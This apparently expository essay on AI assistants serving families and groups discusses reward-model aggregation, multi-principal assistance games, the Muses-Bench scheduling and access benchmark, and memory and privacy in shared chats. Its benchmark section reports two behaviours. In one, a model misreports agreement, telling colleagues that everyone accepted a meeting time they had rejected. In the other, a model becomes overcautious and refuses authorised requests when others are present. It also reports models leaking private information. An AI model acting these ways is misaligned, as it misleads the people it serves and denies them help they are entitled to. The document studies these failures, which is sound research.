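In the third step, developers train the model to maximize its average score minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. With perfect training, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(β · r), where r is the response's score and a larger β means a weaker penalty.

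### Asking about one child at a time

Suppose a school district trains an assistant this way and asks Ana and Ben's mother to compare recommendations for one child at a time. The question about Ana doesn't mention Ben's school, so the mother treats A and B as equally likely, and she does the same for Ana's school when the question is about Ben:

| | Sibling at A | Sibling at B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
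| Ana at A | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Ana at B | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Ben at A | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Ben at B | 7 | 8 | 7.5 |

If she answers according to the averages, she picks A for Ana 88% of the time and B for Ben 73% of the time. The reward model learns that A is 2 points better for Ana and B is 1 point better for Ben. The children's averages sum to 15.5 for AB and 14.5 for AA, so the assistant recommends AB, even though AB is worth 7 to the family and AA is worth 9.

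The mother did allow for the penalty of 3 for sending the children to different schools. Whichever school Ana goes to, Ben has an even chance of going to the other one, so the penalty lowers both of Ana's averages by 1.5. But a comparison uses only the difference between the averages, so the 1.5 cancels.

Training then makes the error worse. If the original model recommends all four placements equally often, the trained model recommends AB 64% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally that seemingly minor errors in the reward model can grow when developers optimise against it.

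Collecting more answers wouldn't help, because families with quite different preferences would answer in the same way:

| | AA | AB | BA | BB | Coupling test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben's family | 9 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| A family that doesn't mind a split | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 0 |
| A family that prefers a split | 6 | 10 | 7 | 5 | −6 |

In all three families, Ana's averages are 8 and 6, and Ben's are 6.5 and 7.5. We can add any number to AA and BB and subtract it from AB and BA without changing these averages, so infinitely many sets of joint utilities fit the same answers. The assistant's choice of AB is right for two of the three families, but we can't tell which two from the answers.

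The outcome also depends on where the mother expects Ana to go. If she thinks Ana is more than two-thirds likely to go to A, she will choose A for Ben as well, and the assistant will get the right answer. The training data include her choice but not her guess about Ana.

### One user per conversation

Standard RLHF data consist of a prompt, two responses and one person's choice between them. Suppose the parents who hand over their child at the bus stop separately ask a chatbot for a quicker journey. Each gets a good answer, and a rater who sees only one of the conversations would approve. A rater would have to compare the two journeys to notice that the parents might no longer meet at the stop, and the data format doesn't include that comparison.

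*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that most alignment methods treat preferences as asocial, meaning independent of other people's preferences and of social norms. This is reasonable, according to the paper, for short interactions that have little to do with the rest of the user's social life, but planning a family's week hardly fits that description.

It also points out that raters usually judge whether a response meets a standard, such as being helpful or harmless, rather than report what they want for themselves. A rater assessing a family timetable can notice that it puts the father in two places at once, but she can't know how much this family would mind a split unless the prompt mentions it.

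Simulations suggest how training can affect people it leaves out. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grid worlds with boxes that could block the way. They trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment, which is roughly how much the user's actions influence what happens next. Compared with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the environments, depending on the conditions.

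These assistants didn't learn from human ratings, and the simulated people never adapted to them, so the percentages don't carry over to chatbots. Adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective would protect the bystander, but it could still leave a couple with no free evening together, even if each partner had plenty of options.

### Many raters, one score

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analysed the effect of pooling when there is hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's answer but isn't given to the reward model. They imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather read about things other than Pell Grants, which help low-income students. The chatbot so learns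 to mention the grants less, which disadvantages the students who need them.

Income is the hidden context in that example. When a parent answers a question about Ben, it could be Ana's school.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks options by their Borda count. This is the average probability that raters prefer an option to the others:

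Borda count of a = (1 / number of options) × Σ P(a preferred to b)

The Borda count depends on how often an option wins, but not on how much better it is. Suppose each parent answering knows where the other child is going, but the data don't record it. If Ben is at A, they choose A for Ana, by 9 to 4. If he is at B, they choose B for her, by 8 to 7. If both cases are equally common and nobody makes mistakes, the two schools tie for Ana, even though the gap is 5 points in the first case and 1 in the second. They tie for Ben too, so the reward model gives the same total to all four placements, including BA, which is worth only 4.

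Pooling can erase a coupling even if the raters compare whole placements. Suppose half the families have the preferences of Ana and Ben's family, and half those of the family that prefers a split. The first half rank the placements AA, BB, AB, BA, and the second half AB, BA, AA, BB. If we score each family's placements 3, 2, 1 and 0 from first to last, AA and AB average 2 points, and BB and BA average 1. The coupling test on these averages gives 2 + 1 − 2 − 1 = 0, although every family has a strong coupling.

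Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign that something unrecorded affects the answers. In the Ana and Ben case, developers could learn from a wide range that the question was incomplete, but they would still have to work out that the missing fact was the sibling's school.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO has the same aggregation problem, because it still learns from pooled comparisons without a theory of whose preferences count.

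Asking raters to pick the best of three options can recover some of the information lost when pairwise comparisons are pooled. Suppose two children can each be placed at A or B. Half the families care only about keeping the children together, half care only about separating them, and everyone chooses at random between placements they like equally. Raters then split 50–50 on every pair of placements, as they would if no family cared. But if each family picks the best of AA, AB and BB, half choose AB and a quarter choose each of the others, whereas families that didn't care would choose each option a third of the time.

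*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies a standard model in which people's utilities for different options are correlated. It proves that pairwise comparisons are consistent with infinitely many versions of the model, while best-of-three answers identify one. These correlations describe which options the same people tend to like, so they can reveal a preference for being together only if each option is a whole placement.

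### Repairs for disagreement

Much of the work on improving RLHF starts from disagreement among raters. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 Americans and Germans rate chatbot responses on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness. People who rated the same response on the same quality disagreed 85.3% of the time. Training on all their ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's rating.

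This is good evidence against discarding minority answers. But each participant rated alone, and Ali and colleagues compared categories such as women and conservatives, whose members don't share a car or choose schools together. A method can represent each of these groups fairly without learning anything about couplings within a family.

Personalised reward models go further and learn a separate score for each person. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) does this by labelling each comparison with an anonymous code for the rater, and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) infers a new person's preferences from a few answers. The second paper scores a response as

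rᵢ(x, y) = θᵢ · φ(x, y)

where φ lists features of the response and θᵢ records how much person i cares about each one. If one of the features is whether the siblings share a school, this could distinguish families that want their children together from those that want them apart. But if the mother has only answered questions about one child at a time, her personal model will make the same mistake as before.

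Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that personalisation can help people with unusual tastes without making anyone else worse off. That is plausible when everyone gets their own answer. But two parents who each have an accurate personal model still have to agree on one school run, and personalisation doesn't give them a way to do that.

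Social choice theory is the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should use it to decide whom to ask for feedback, what to ask and how to combine the answers. They also discuss which alternatives people should evaluate, and suggest that people could give feedback on whole conversations or long-term interactions instead of single responses.

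Whether social choice can help Ana and Ben depends on which alternatives are put to a vote. As in the first section, no aggregation rule can make up for voting on each child's school separately.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show how easily a formal model can build in the separate votes. Their model defines each person's utility as a weighted sum of features, which can be as complex as the designer likes, so one could record whether siblings share a school. But the model measures welfare as an average over separate decisions. If Ana's and Ben's school places are separate decisions, the model adds up their values with no term linking them, so the feature works only if a single decision covers both children.

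### Robots with several people to serve

In an assistance game, a robot acts for a person whose reward function it doesn't know and has to infer. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extended this to several people with different wishes. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a second paper with the same main title, have the robot watch each person act and then choose the sequence of states and actions τ that maximises

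W(R₁(τ), R₂(τ), …, R_N(τ))

Each Rᵢ is one person's reward, and W could be their sum or their minimum. Everyone's reward depends on the same τ, so this framework can represent couplings. For example, if the state of the world includes both children's schools, each parent's reward can be 3 lower whenever the schools differ.

The robot might still fail to learn this from what it sees. If it watched the members of the family from the last section one at a time, it would see each of them put on the documentary and never learn that they prefer the musical when they watch together.

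Both papers are mainly about people who mislead the robot to get their way. Gibbard proved that any rule that gives nobody a reason to do this must limit the possible outcomes to two, let one person choose, or pick at random between rules of these kinds. The papers' remedy is to have the robot learn from actions that have real consequences for the person who performs them. In a vote with three people and three options, this cuts the share of preferences that give someone a reason to mislead the robot from a third to a ninth, if people care as much about the direct result of their action as about the robot's later choice.

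A mother is less likely to pretend she loves lentils if she has to eat what she cooks. But Ana and Ben's parents want the same thing and have no reason to lie, so the school assistant was missing something other than honest answers.

### Norms that people agree on

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that AI systems follow norms that the people affected have negotiated, or would agree to if they negotiated, instead of maximising a sum of preferences. One reason it gives is that following a limited set of norms is easier for a system than inferring everything that everyone wants.

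A norm can express a coupling directly. For example, a family might agree that the children will go to the same school unless one of them needs something the school can't offer. This rule covers both children together, so a system that follows it won't recommend AB just because A is slightly better for Ana and B for Ben. But the rule doesn't help the system choose between AA and BB. Like Wake County's guarantee, it also doesn't specify how much better a second school would have to be to justify a split. Norms can also omit couplings, as ratings do. A rule such as "Every child goes to the nearest school with a free place" could split many siblings.

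The same paper accepts, as a partial solution, utility functions that give weight to other people's utilities. These can represent a mother who cares about the father's football evening. But as with the manager's bonuses in the first section, caring about someone else doesn't in itself create a coupling, so these functions alone wouldn't keep Ana and Ben together.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object more broadly to preference models, including those behind RLHF. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, they argue that such models "reduce social meanings to private utilities" and can't properly represent people who think as members of a group. This objection fits the couple who keep up the Sunday lunches because they promised to. It is less convincing for school places, because the table of four utilities for Ana and Ben is an ordinary preference model and includes the coupling. Edelman and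 colleagues describe their own alternative, which would record the reasons behind people's values, as still mostly theoretical.

### Scoring whole placements

A defender of RLHF can say that the problem is in the data, since a reward model can also score a plan for the whole family. If the mother compares whole placements, she will choose AA over AB 88% of the time and BB over BA 98% of the time. The formula turns these rates into gaps of 2 and 4 points, which add up to the coupling of 6. Two well-chosen comparisons, repeated often enough to measure the rates, therefore recover the coupling that was lost when the questions were about one child.

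This reply is right about the Bradley–Terry formula and attributes the problem mostly to the questions, but the reward model must also be able to use the answers. Suppose its only features are whether Ana is at A and whether Ben is at A. Even if the mother compares every pair of whole placements equally often, the best fit still gives AB the highest score. If we add a feature for whether both are at the same school, weights of 2, −1 and 3 reproduce all her preferences, and the 3 is the split cost. The large neural networks that developers use as reward models can learn such combinations without being given the extra feature, if the training data contain enough examples.

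It is easy to add context to a model without changing which option it ranks higher. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* course slides give the example of a reviewer who has already read two similar papers and is less interested in a third. The slides propose adding a term for the reviewer's situation, such as her workload, to the score of every paper. When she compares two papers, the term is the same for both and cancels, just as half the split cost did in the mother's answers. The term could still affect whether she agrees to review anything. It can change which paper she prefers only if it depends on the paper as well as on what she has already read.

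The number of possible plans is a more practical problem. With ten daycares and two children, there are 100 placements and 4,950 pairs to compare. With three children, there are 1,000 placements and nearly half a million pairs. No family will answer that many questions, so the reward model has to generalise from a few comparisons or from other families. A general dislike of splitting the children should carry over quite well, but a willingness to split them only between two daycares on the same street probably won't.

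Programs that check answers could replace some of the human feedback. A checker can reject a plan in which the mother's bus leaves before the father's arrives, and developers can train a model against it without raters. But a checker can't determine how many extra minutes of driving a shared school is worth.

Asking about whole placements also doesn't settle whose answers to use. In the earlier example where Ana and Ben's mother does all the school runs, she prefers AA and their father prefers AB. The assistant learns to keep the children together if she makes the comparisons, and to send them to different schools if he does. Either parent's data will look consistent on its own.

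## How well do AI assistants serve several people at once?

Ana and Ben's parents could both join the same chat with an assistant, but most chat models have no separate role for a second parent. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that developers usually train a language model on conversations with three roles: a system role for the developer's instructions, a user role and an assistant role. An app that serves both parents has to put their messages into the one user role, with labels such as "Mother" and "Father" in the text.

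This format can preserve couplings. If the mother writes that her bus leaves at 17:40 and the father writes that his arrives at 17:42, the model receives both facts and could notice the problem. But the format lacks a reliable record of who said what, who may decide and who may see the answer. The labels are ordinary text, so unless the app checks them, the father could type that the mother agrees and add her label. Yang and colleagues tried three ways of labelling speakers and found little difference in how well models controlled access to private information. They couldn't compare these with separate roles for each person, because the interfaces they used didn't offer such roles.

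In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) use the term "single-user assumption" for organising information and authority around one main person. Their review of 58 studies also covers people who never use the assistant. For example, a voice assistant may hear a visiting grandmother and treat her words as its owner's.

### Finding a time for everyone

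Yang and colleagues tested 26 models in simulated workplaces with a benchmark called Muses-Bench. They describe the assistant's job as maximising a weighted sum of the users' utilities, like the one in Harsanyi's theorem, with each person's weight reflecting their priority. The assistant must also obey fixed rules about rank and privacy. The benchmark has three tasks:

- **Following instructions.** When colleagues' requests conflict, the assistant must follow the person with more authority. A chief executive's order to stop developing a product overrides an engineer's request to continue.
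- **Controlling access.** The assistant guards something like a salary database. It must answer the people on a list and refuse everyone else, including those who invent an authorisation.
- **Arranging a meeting.** The assistant asks colleagues when they are free and looks for a time that suits everyone who has to attend. Another language model plays the colleagues.

These are the scores, out of 100, for five of the leading models:

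| Model | Chose the right instructions | Carried them out | Kept secrets from the wrong people | Answered the right people | Arranged a valid meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75.6 | 92.2 | 97.6 | 74.8 | 73.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |

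Meetings were the hardest task. GLM-5.3 failed in a fifth of cases, and most other leading models failed in about a third. The margin of error is several percentage points, so the order of the models below GLM-5.3 could easily change in another test.

GLM-5.3 succeeded in 85.2% of the meeting problems where everyone stated their availability at the start, and in 75.0% of those where people held some of it back until the assistant asked. Each kind made up half of the 216 problems. Success also fell as groups grew from two people towards 20.

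An assistant can lose track of what one person in a group has said. In one case, Llama 3 70B, an older model, proposed Wednesday at 10:30 to six colleagues. Rupert replied that he had system maintenance then and could only manage 11:00 or 14:00. Oliver said he could do 11:00 or 13:00. The model then wrote that everyone agreed on 10:30 and told Rupert that the time worked for him too. It never checked whether the other four could do 11:00, which suited both Rupert and Oliver.

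Yang and colleagues then had four models schedule the same meetings through a single organiser, who answered for everyone from their calendars. Success rose by 15 to 32 points. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 63.0% to 94.4% when all availability was known at the start. The models could usually find a time, so most of their difficulty came from dealing with several people. Part of the gain may have come from removing negotiation, since the organiser didn't make counteroffers. The scores also depended on which model played the colleagues, falling by 3 to 28 points when a weaker one did.

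An assistant would also plan more reliably if one parent spoke for the whole family, but it would have only the information that parent knew and chose to report.

The presence of other people can also change how an assistant treats a legitimate request. In the access task, GPT-5.2 answered 99.5% of authorised requests when no unauthorised people were in the conversation, but it became so cautious when they were present that it answered only 60.3%. It leaked nothing in these shared conversations, but it leaked information in about a third of the conversations it had with an unauthorised person alone. The other three models tested this way also served authorised people better when those people were alone, though by smaller margins.

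OpenAI's models improved at arranging meetings, from 53.5% for GPT-5.1 to 59.7% for GPT-5.2, 64.4% for GPT-5.4 and 68.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newest models in the benchmark are GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3, and later ones will probably do better.

### A meeting that both parents can attend

Even a perfect score on Muses-Bench wouldn't mean that a model could handle couplings. Suppose Ana's teacher wants to see her parents, and both are free on Thursday evening. The value to the family is 5 if only one parent goes and 0 if neither does. If both go, the meeting is worth 6, but a sitter for Ben costs 4, so the total is 2. The test from the first section gives 2 + 0 − 5 − 5 = −8.

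Each parent can truthfully say "I'm free on Thursday", and an assistant that looks for a time when everyone is available will book them both. Muses-Bench would count that as a success. It also measures the share of invited people who can attend, and the assistant scores best on that too when both parents can.

The weighted sum can include couplings, as in the assistance games of the last section. But Yang and colleagues fixed the utilities when they built the tasks, and in the meeting task each person's utility depends on their own availability. They describe the benchmark as a test of whether models comply with explicit rules, and leave the general problem of combining preferences to later work. The benchmark therefore measures whether an assistant can find a feasible time and respect rank, which a family assistant would also need to do.

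Rank is harder to define at home than in an office, since a father may decide about the car and a ten-year-old about her own bedside lamp. In one variation, Yang and colleagues told four models that authority came from responsibility for a task, and gave most of that responsibility to interns and other juniors. Three models followed the rule about as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points, which suggests that it still deferred somewhat to senior job titles. An assistant with a similar habit might follow a parent's wishes about the lamp over the child's.

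### Families that haven't decided yet

Muses-Bench gives every simulated colleague a fixed set of wishes before the conversation begins, but real families often work out what they want as they go. For *You Can't Just Automate It* (2026), Hong, Chen and colleagues visited 21 Taiwanese families who owned devices such as voice assistants and automatic lights. They interviewed 23 parents and 23 children aged 7 to 12 about how the household used energy, then asked parents and children to design a device together.

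A mother the researchers call Nicole asked who a device should listen to when everyone wants to control it. "First, we have to agree," she said, on when to use the air conditioning, what temperature is comfortable and whether children should choose for their own rooms. But her family had never held a meeting about it and she laughed at the idea, so an assistant that needed them to announce an agreement would have to wait a long time. The family's rules came from daily reminders to turn things off, and her daughter Mia reminded her parents as well.

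Some of the families' solutions would be hard to discover through a survey. Another mother, Melissa, has an older son who gets hot at night and a younger one who gets cold. She keeps the air conditioning from getting too cold, gives the older boy a thin blanket and the younger a thick one, and lets the older boy point the fan at himself. Once he is asleep, she turns the fan down and points it at the floor. The best room temperature depends on the blankets and the fan, so a thermostat that averaged the boys' favourite temperatures could not arrive at this arrangement.

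Other disagreements went unresolved. Brandon, an engineer, set the water heater to 42°C because he thought it wasteful to heat water and then mix it with cold. His wife, Ashley, raised it to 50°C in winter. He turned it down again, and she sometimes discovered this after undressing. Eventually she gave in and got used to resetting it before each shower. Someone who looked only at the heater's history would think the household wanted 42°C on some days and 50°C on others.

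The families disagreed about whether technology should take over such negotiations. Tyler, a father who had linked his home's sensors, fans and lights, said, "The best way is no communication." A boy called Noah thought a robot would be better than his mother at reminding people about the air conditioning, "because it is not a person". Ashley wanted an app that showed how much electricity each appliance used, so that she and Brandon could argue from the same figures.

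Tyler's approach saves work only while the family's routine stays the same. Brandon had set up a timer for the air conditioning in his daughter's room, but she fell asleep at a different time each night. Instead of discussing the air conditioning with Brandon, Ashley now had to wait every night until their daughter was asleep and start the timer by hand. When she forgot, Brandon messaged her the next morning to say the air conditioning was still running.

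Hong and colleagues suggest that a device could show who chose a setting and whose comfort it serves, and that settings could expire unless the family confirms them. These features would help Ashley challenge the 42°C limit but would also give a tired family one more thing to discuss. Nobody in the study tried such a device. In 19 of the 21 families only one parent took part, so most of what we know about the parents who didn't take part comes from their partners and children.

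### An assistant that answers everyone separately

In *Plural Voices, Single Agent*, Chandra and Navneet (2025) describe an assistant they built for households that include children, older people and neurodivergent people, such as those with autism or ADHD. They held a two-hour online workshop with 12 people and then tested a prototype with 36. Participants often complained that home assistants gave some family members more attention than others. A child who wanted to help plan a family film night said that the AI "only listened to my dad". A man said the assistant always answered his wife first. The children in the workshop wanted fair turns.

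In one test, four people in a home typed conflicting requests at midnight. A child wanted to play something noisy, one adult wanted to celebrate, another needed quiet, and an older person wanted everything switched off. The researchers judged their assistant a success because it gave each person a considerate and relevant reply. But everyone in the home hears the same noise, and separate replies don't settle their disagreement over whether the music stays on.

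The paper reports its scores inconsistently, so we can't use them to judge how well the assistant did. In the abstract, the assistant scores 90% for fairness and a system that used several models scores 85%. In the introduction, the scores are 82% and 61%. The complaints are more useful, although, like the scores, they come from only a few volunteers.

### Dividing up the homework

Parents who both help with homework have to divide the work, and their preferences can change once they see how the child reacts. In *Division of Labor and Collaboration Between Parents in Family Education*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 mothers and six fathers in China, each from a different household, with children in the first three years of school. Work schedules and expectations about mothers shaped much of the division. Some couples also split the subjects, with fathers taking maths and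 mothers taking Chinese.

Children often upset these arrangements. One father said that if his son couldn't follow his explanation, he handed over to the boy's mother. In another family, the son stopped asking his father for help because the explanations confused him. If we had surveyed these parents before the school year, they could have told us their plan but not whether it would last through the first week. This is evidence that some household preferences form through trying things out, as the first section suggested, and that someone outside the original agreement can change them.

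Several parents hoped AI could help them renegotiate how work was shared. One mother wanted it to record the time and effort she put in and tell her husband about it in a neutral tone, so that he would take over some of the work. Wang and colleagues argue against having the AI judge what is fair, because families have no agreed standard of fairness. They propose that it help parents note difficult moments and talk about them later. The mother's husband might describe the same events differently, so an assistant that relied on her notes alone would give just her side, even if its tone was neutral.

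In *ParPal*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that divides work among parents and grandparents. The adults enter their free hours, their strengths and the week's learning goals. The system runs on GPT-4o. It breaks the goals into small tasks, assigns each to an adult and draws up a timetable. Before giving it to families, the researchers had two experts rate plans for ten invented households. The experts were least satisfied with how practical the plans were. Some plans put tasks at times when no adult was free, and one scheduled the second and third cleaning of the same desk within a single half-hour.

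The experts also marked plans down for assigning two adults to one task. The researchers wanted each person's tasks to be independent, so they counted a joint exercise session followed by a shared review as a mistake. They chose GPT-4o over Claude 4.5 partly because Claude suggested more activities for the family to do together. Yet one prompt printed in the paper specifies tasks "suitable for parents and a child to complete together", and none requires tasks to be independent. Unless the evaluation used different wording, the models may have been roughly following the prompt.

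Chen and colleagues have a good reason for their rule, since two adults who must sit down together need to be free at the same time. They suggest that planners treat this as a drawback, but a planner that counts only the drawback will always separate people. The Dutch parents in the first section's study would have given up money to look after their children together, so planners need to count the benefit too. Whether joint homework is worth the trouble then depends on the family.

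Eleven families used ParPal for at least a week. They said it made hidden work visible and clarified who was responsible for what. But more than half of them stopped carrying out the tasks it had divided up, though they kept using it for help with individual tasks, such as checking answers. Free time and stress changed too quickly for a weekly plan, and parents wanted to revise parts of it as they went. Some mothers passed tasks to grandparents in person instead of through the app. The study is only weak evidence about families in general, because it had 11 families recruited largely through personal contacts, but they used the assistant at home rather than just imagining one.

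### Group chats and shared memory

People can now bring a general-purpose assistant into a group without a special app. OpenAI's *Group chats in ChatGPT* describes a feature in which ChatGPT follows a group's conversation and decides when to reply. Anyone in the group can also mention it by name to get an answer. TechRadar's *ChatGPT enters the group chat globally* reports that groups can have up to 20 people and that OpenAI wants them to use the feature for planning and making decisions.

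Each group can have its own custom instructions, which tell ChatGPT how to respond there. According to Tech Edition (2025), members can set these themselves and can add or remove people. A family could use the instructions to record an agreement, such as keeping the children at the same school unless one of them has a special need. But letting every member set the instructions doesn't settle what should happen if the mother and father write conflicting ones. The August 2026 audit of aggregation rules found that when people's ratings conflict, language models usually pick a way to combine them without asking.

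ChatGPT's group chats retain traces of its single-user design. Each reply counts towards the usage limit of the one person ChatGPT is answering, even though everyone can read it. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Toggle for Personal Memory & Custom Instructions in Group Chats*, asks for an option to apply the group creator's memory and instructions, and complains that ChatGPT treats this person as a stranger instead of "the central user". In a family chat, that option would favor the creator's habits and wishes over those of other members.

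Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* sorts the parties that Claude serves into three kinds of "principals" by role: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products with Claude, and the end users. These roles distinguish a company that sells a family calendar from the family that uses it. But a mother, a father and a teenager are all end users, so their roles don't determine which of them Claude should follow if they disagree about bedtime.

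### What an assistant learns from one person about another

An assistant often needs private information to notice that one person's plans affect another's. Suppose a mother tells it in a private chat that she has a medical appointment every Thursday and doesn't want the family to know yet. If the father then asks the assistant to plan the family's week, it should keep her Thursdays free without telling him why.

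*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill in 562 simulated workplace conversations. The assistant spoke for one employee in a team of 20 and had notes from that person's earlier conversations, which mixed private facts with practical constraints. At the end of each conversation, a colleague asked the assistant a question. A good answer would use a constraint, such as the need for a lighter workload, without revealing the illness behind it. In another version of the test, only the colleague who asked would see the reply.

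Even with a note about who shouldn't receive the information, GPT-5.5 revealed something private in 26.7% of group conversations, compared with 14.2% of one-to-one replies. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 23.5% and 9.9%. A family is much smaller than a team of 20, which should make it easier to keep track of who knows what, but relatives can also infer more from a small detail. If the assistant says only that Thursdays don't work, the father may quickly guess who can't make Thursdays.

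OpenAI's products handle this in two ways. ChatGPT doesn't use personal memory in group chats, so nothing from the mother's private chats can reach the father there, but it also won't know about her Thursdays unless she mentions them. In a shared project, according to OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on all the project's chats, files and instructions. That would help it connect the parents' plans, but both would have to remember that anything they put there may affect an answer to someone else.

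Families may want something in between. For *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety*, Wen, Liu and Yao (2025) interviewed 13 American parents and their teenagers separately, then brought each pair together for a two-hour design session. The families imagined several assistants, including a household manager, a tutor and a therapist, with boundaries between what each one knew. The teenagers wanted a say in what their parents would learn.

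Separate memories protect a teenager's confidences, but they can also hide how her needs affect someone else's schedule. Suppose Ana tells the therapist that she is afraid to walk home alone on Tuesdays. The household manager doesn't know this, so it gives her father a late shift that day because nobody seems to need him. Wen and colleagues propose combining separate memories with selective sharing and consent given during the conversation. The therapist could then ask Ana for permission to share only that she needs a lift on Tuesdays.

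## How could a system find out what a group prefers?

Even if Ana agrees to tell the household's assistant that she needs a lift on Tuesdays, the assistant still has to choose what else to ask the family, because it can't ask about everything. Suppose four people can each take their summer holiday in any of ten weeks. There are then 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 possible combinations, and rating them all at ten seconds each would take nearly 28 hours.

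| What the family reports | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| A score for each person's own weeks | 40 |
| A coupling for every combination of weeks, for each of the six pairs of people | 600 more |
| The same for each of the four trios | 4,000 more |
| A separate score for every joint outcome | 10,000 |

Scoring each person and each pair takes 640 numbers. A system can often work with far fewer by assuming that the scores follow a pattern. If a pair's score depends only on whether the two people are away in the same week, each pair needs one number instead of 100, and the family has to report only 46 in total.

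Testing only pairs can miss a coupling that involves three people. Suppose a mother, a father and a grandmother live with a toddler. Each adult's evening out is worth 2 to the family, but if all three go out they need a sitter, which costs 9. One adult out is worth 2, two are worth 4, and three are worth 6 − 9 = −3. If the grandmother stays at home, the coupling test for the two parents gives 4 + 0 − 2 − 2 = 0. If she goes out, it gives −3 + 2 − 4 − 4 = −9. A system that asked about every pair while the third adult was at home would find no couplings and would send all three out.

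### Preference languages

The family could have prevented this by stating that someone has to be at home. A preference language is a fixed set of statements that people can make about joint outcomes, chosen so that a few statements cover many outcomes. Koriyama's daycare form, with its two questions about siblings, is a very small preference language.

A conditional-preference network uses statements of the form "if Ana is at A, we prefer A for Ben". Suppose the mother picks her holiday week first, the father's ranking of weeks depends only on hers, the son's only on the father's, and the daughter's only on the son's. The mother needs one list, and the other three need ten each, one for each week the person before them might take. These 31 short lists replace scores for all 10,000 combinations of weeks. The system can then easily find the best outcome by taking the mother's favourite week,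 then the father's favourite given hers, and so on down the chain.

Ana and Ben's family doesn't fit this pattern, because each child's best school is wherever the other one goes. Stating this rules out both split placements but doesn't show whether AA or BB is better, so the family has to answer one more question, about moving both children at once. The network also records only order, so a system can't use it to work out how many extra minutes of driving the family would accept to avoid a split. If each person's ranking depends on all three of the others, each person needs 1,000 lists.

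Bundle bids, which come from auctions where people want combinations of goods, do record amounts. The laboratory from the first section could bid 4 for a microscope or 9 for a microscope with its camera, and would get at most one of the two bundles. It could likewise bid 4 for one microscope or 5 for two. A family applying for school places could bid points instead of money, so that richer families can't win by spending more.

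People must put a number on every bundle they might want, which is difficult. A parent may list only five of the 100 ways to place two children in ten daycares. The program must then estimate the value of the other 95 or treat them as worthless. More expressive forms may not help much, since hardly any parents in Koriyama used the free-text box to state a more flexible ranking.

### Choosing apart, then together

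Languages like these also assume that the family has already agreed on what it wants. Hensher, Beck and Rose (2011), in *Accounting for Preference and Scale Heterogeneity*, point out that most studies of car buying model a single decision-maker, although several members of a household often influence the choice. Black, Hensher and Rose (2008) set out a way to study two people negotiating over a car, and in 2009 researchers in Australia used this kind of experiment with 235 pairs of people, each pair from the same household.

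In *Power and the illusion of control* (Beck and Rose, 2015), the two members of each pair went to separate places and each made four choices between a petrol, a diesel and a hybrid car, which differed in price, seats, running costs and other features. If both picked the same car, the researchers recorded it as the pair's choice. If not, each learned what the other had picked and could keep or change their choice, for up to three rounds.

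The researchers then estimated how much each person counted. In the simplest version, apart from a constant, the value of a car to the pair is

V(pair) = ω · V(main user) + (1 − ω) · V(partner)

The two individual values come from the choices people made alone, and ω is the weight that best explains what the pair chose. In *Random Regret and Random Utility*, Beck, Chorus and colleagues (2012) put the main user's weight between 0.75 and 0.86, depending on the model.

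A single overall weight may be misleading. When Beck and Rose estimated a separate weight for each feature, they found no clear departure from equal influence over price and seats, though these estimates were imprecise. On whether to accept a diesel, the main user's weight was about 0.87. A system that had learned "the main user counts for 85%" could wrongly apply that weight to price. The estimates also differed from what people reported when asked to divide 100 points of influence for each feature. Main users gave themselves 55 on average, and their partners gave themselves 50.

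The pairs had agreed on 55% of the cars before any negotiation, and those choices reveal little about who has more influence. The procedure also assumes that two people who pick the same car separately would pick it together. There is reason to doubt this, because the Norfolk couples sometimes jointly rejected a lottery that both partners had chosen alone.

A system can look for preferences of the pair that the weighted sum leaves out. Beck and colleagues also fitted a model that treats each pair as a single buyer with its own tastes. It did better than all three weighted models on the paper's measure of fit, which penalises extra parameters. This might mean that pairs want something their members' separate choices don't predict. But the researchers tried many versions of the single-buyer model, which gives it an advantage, and the weighted models can't allow for pairs choosing more or less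 consistently than individuals do.

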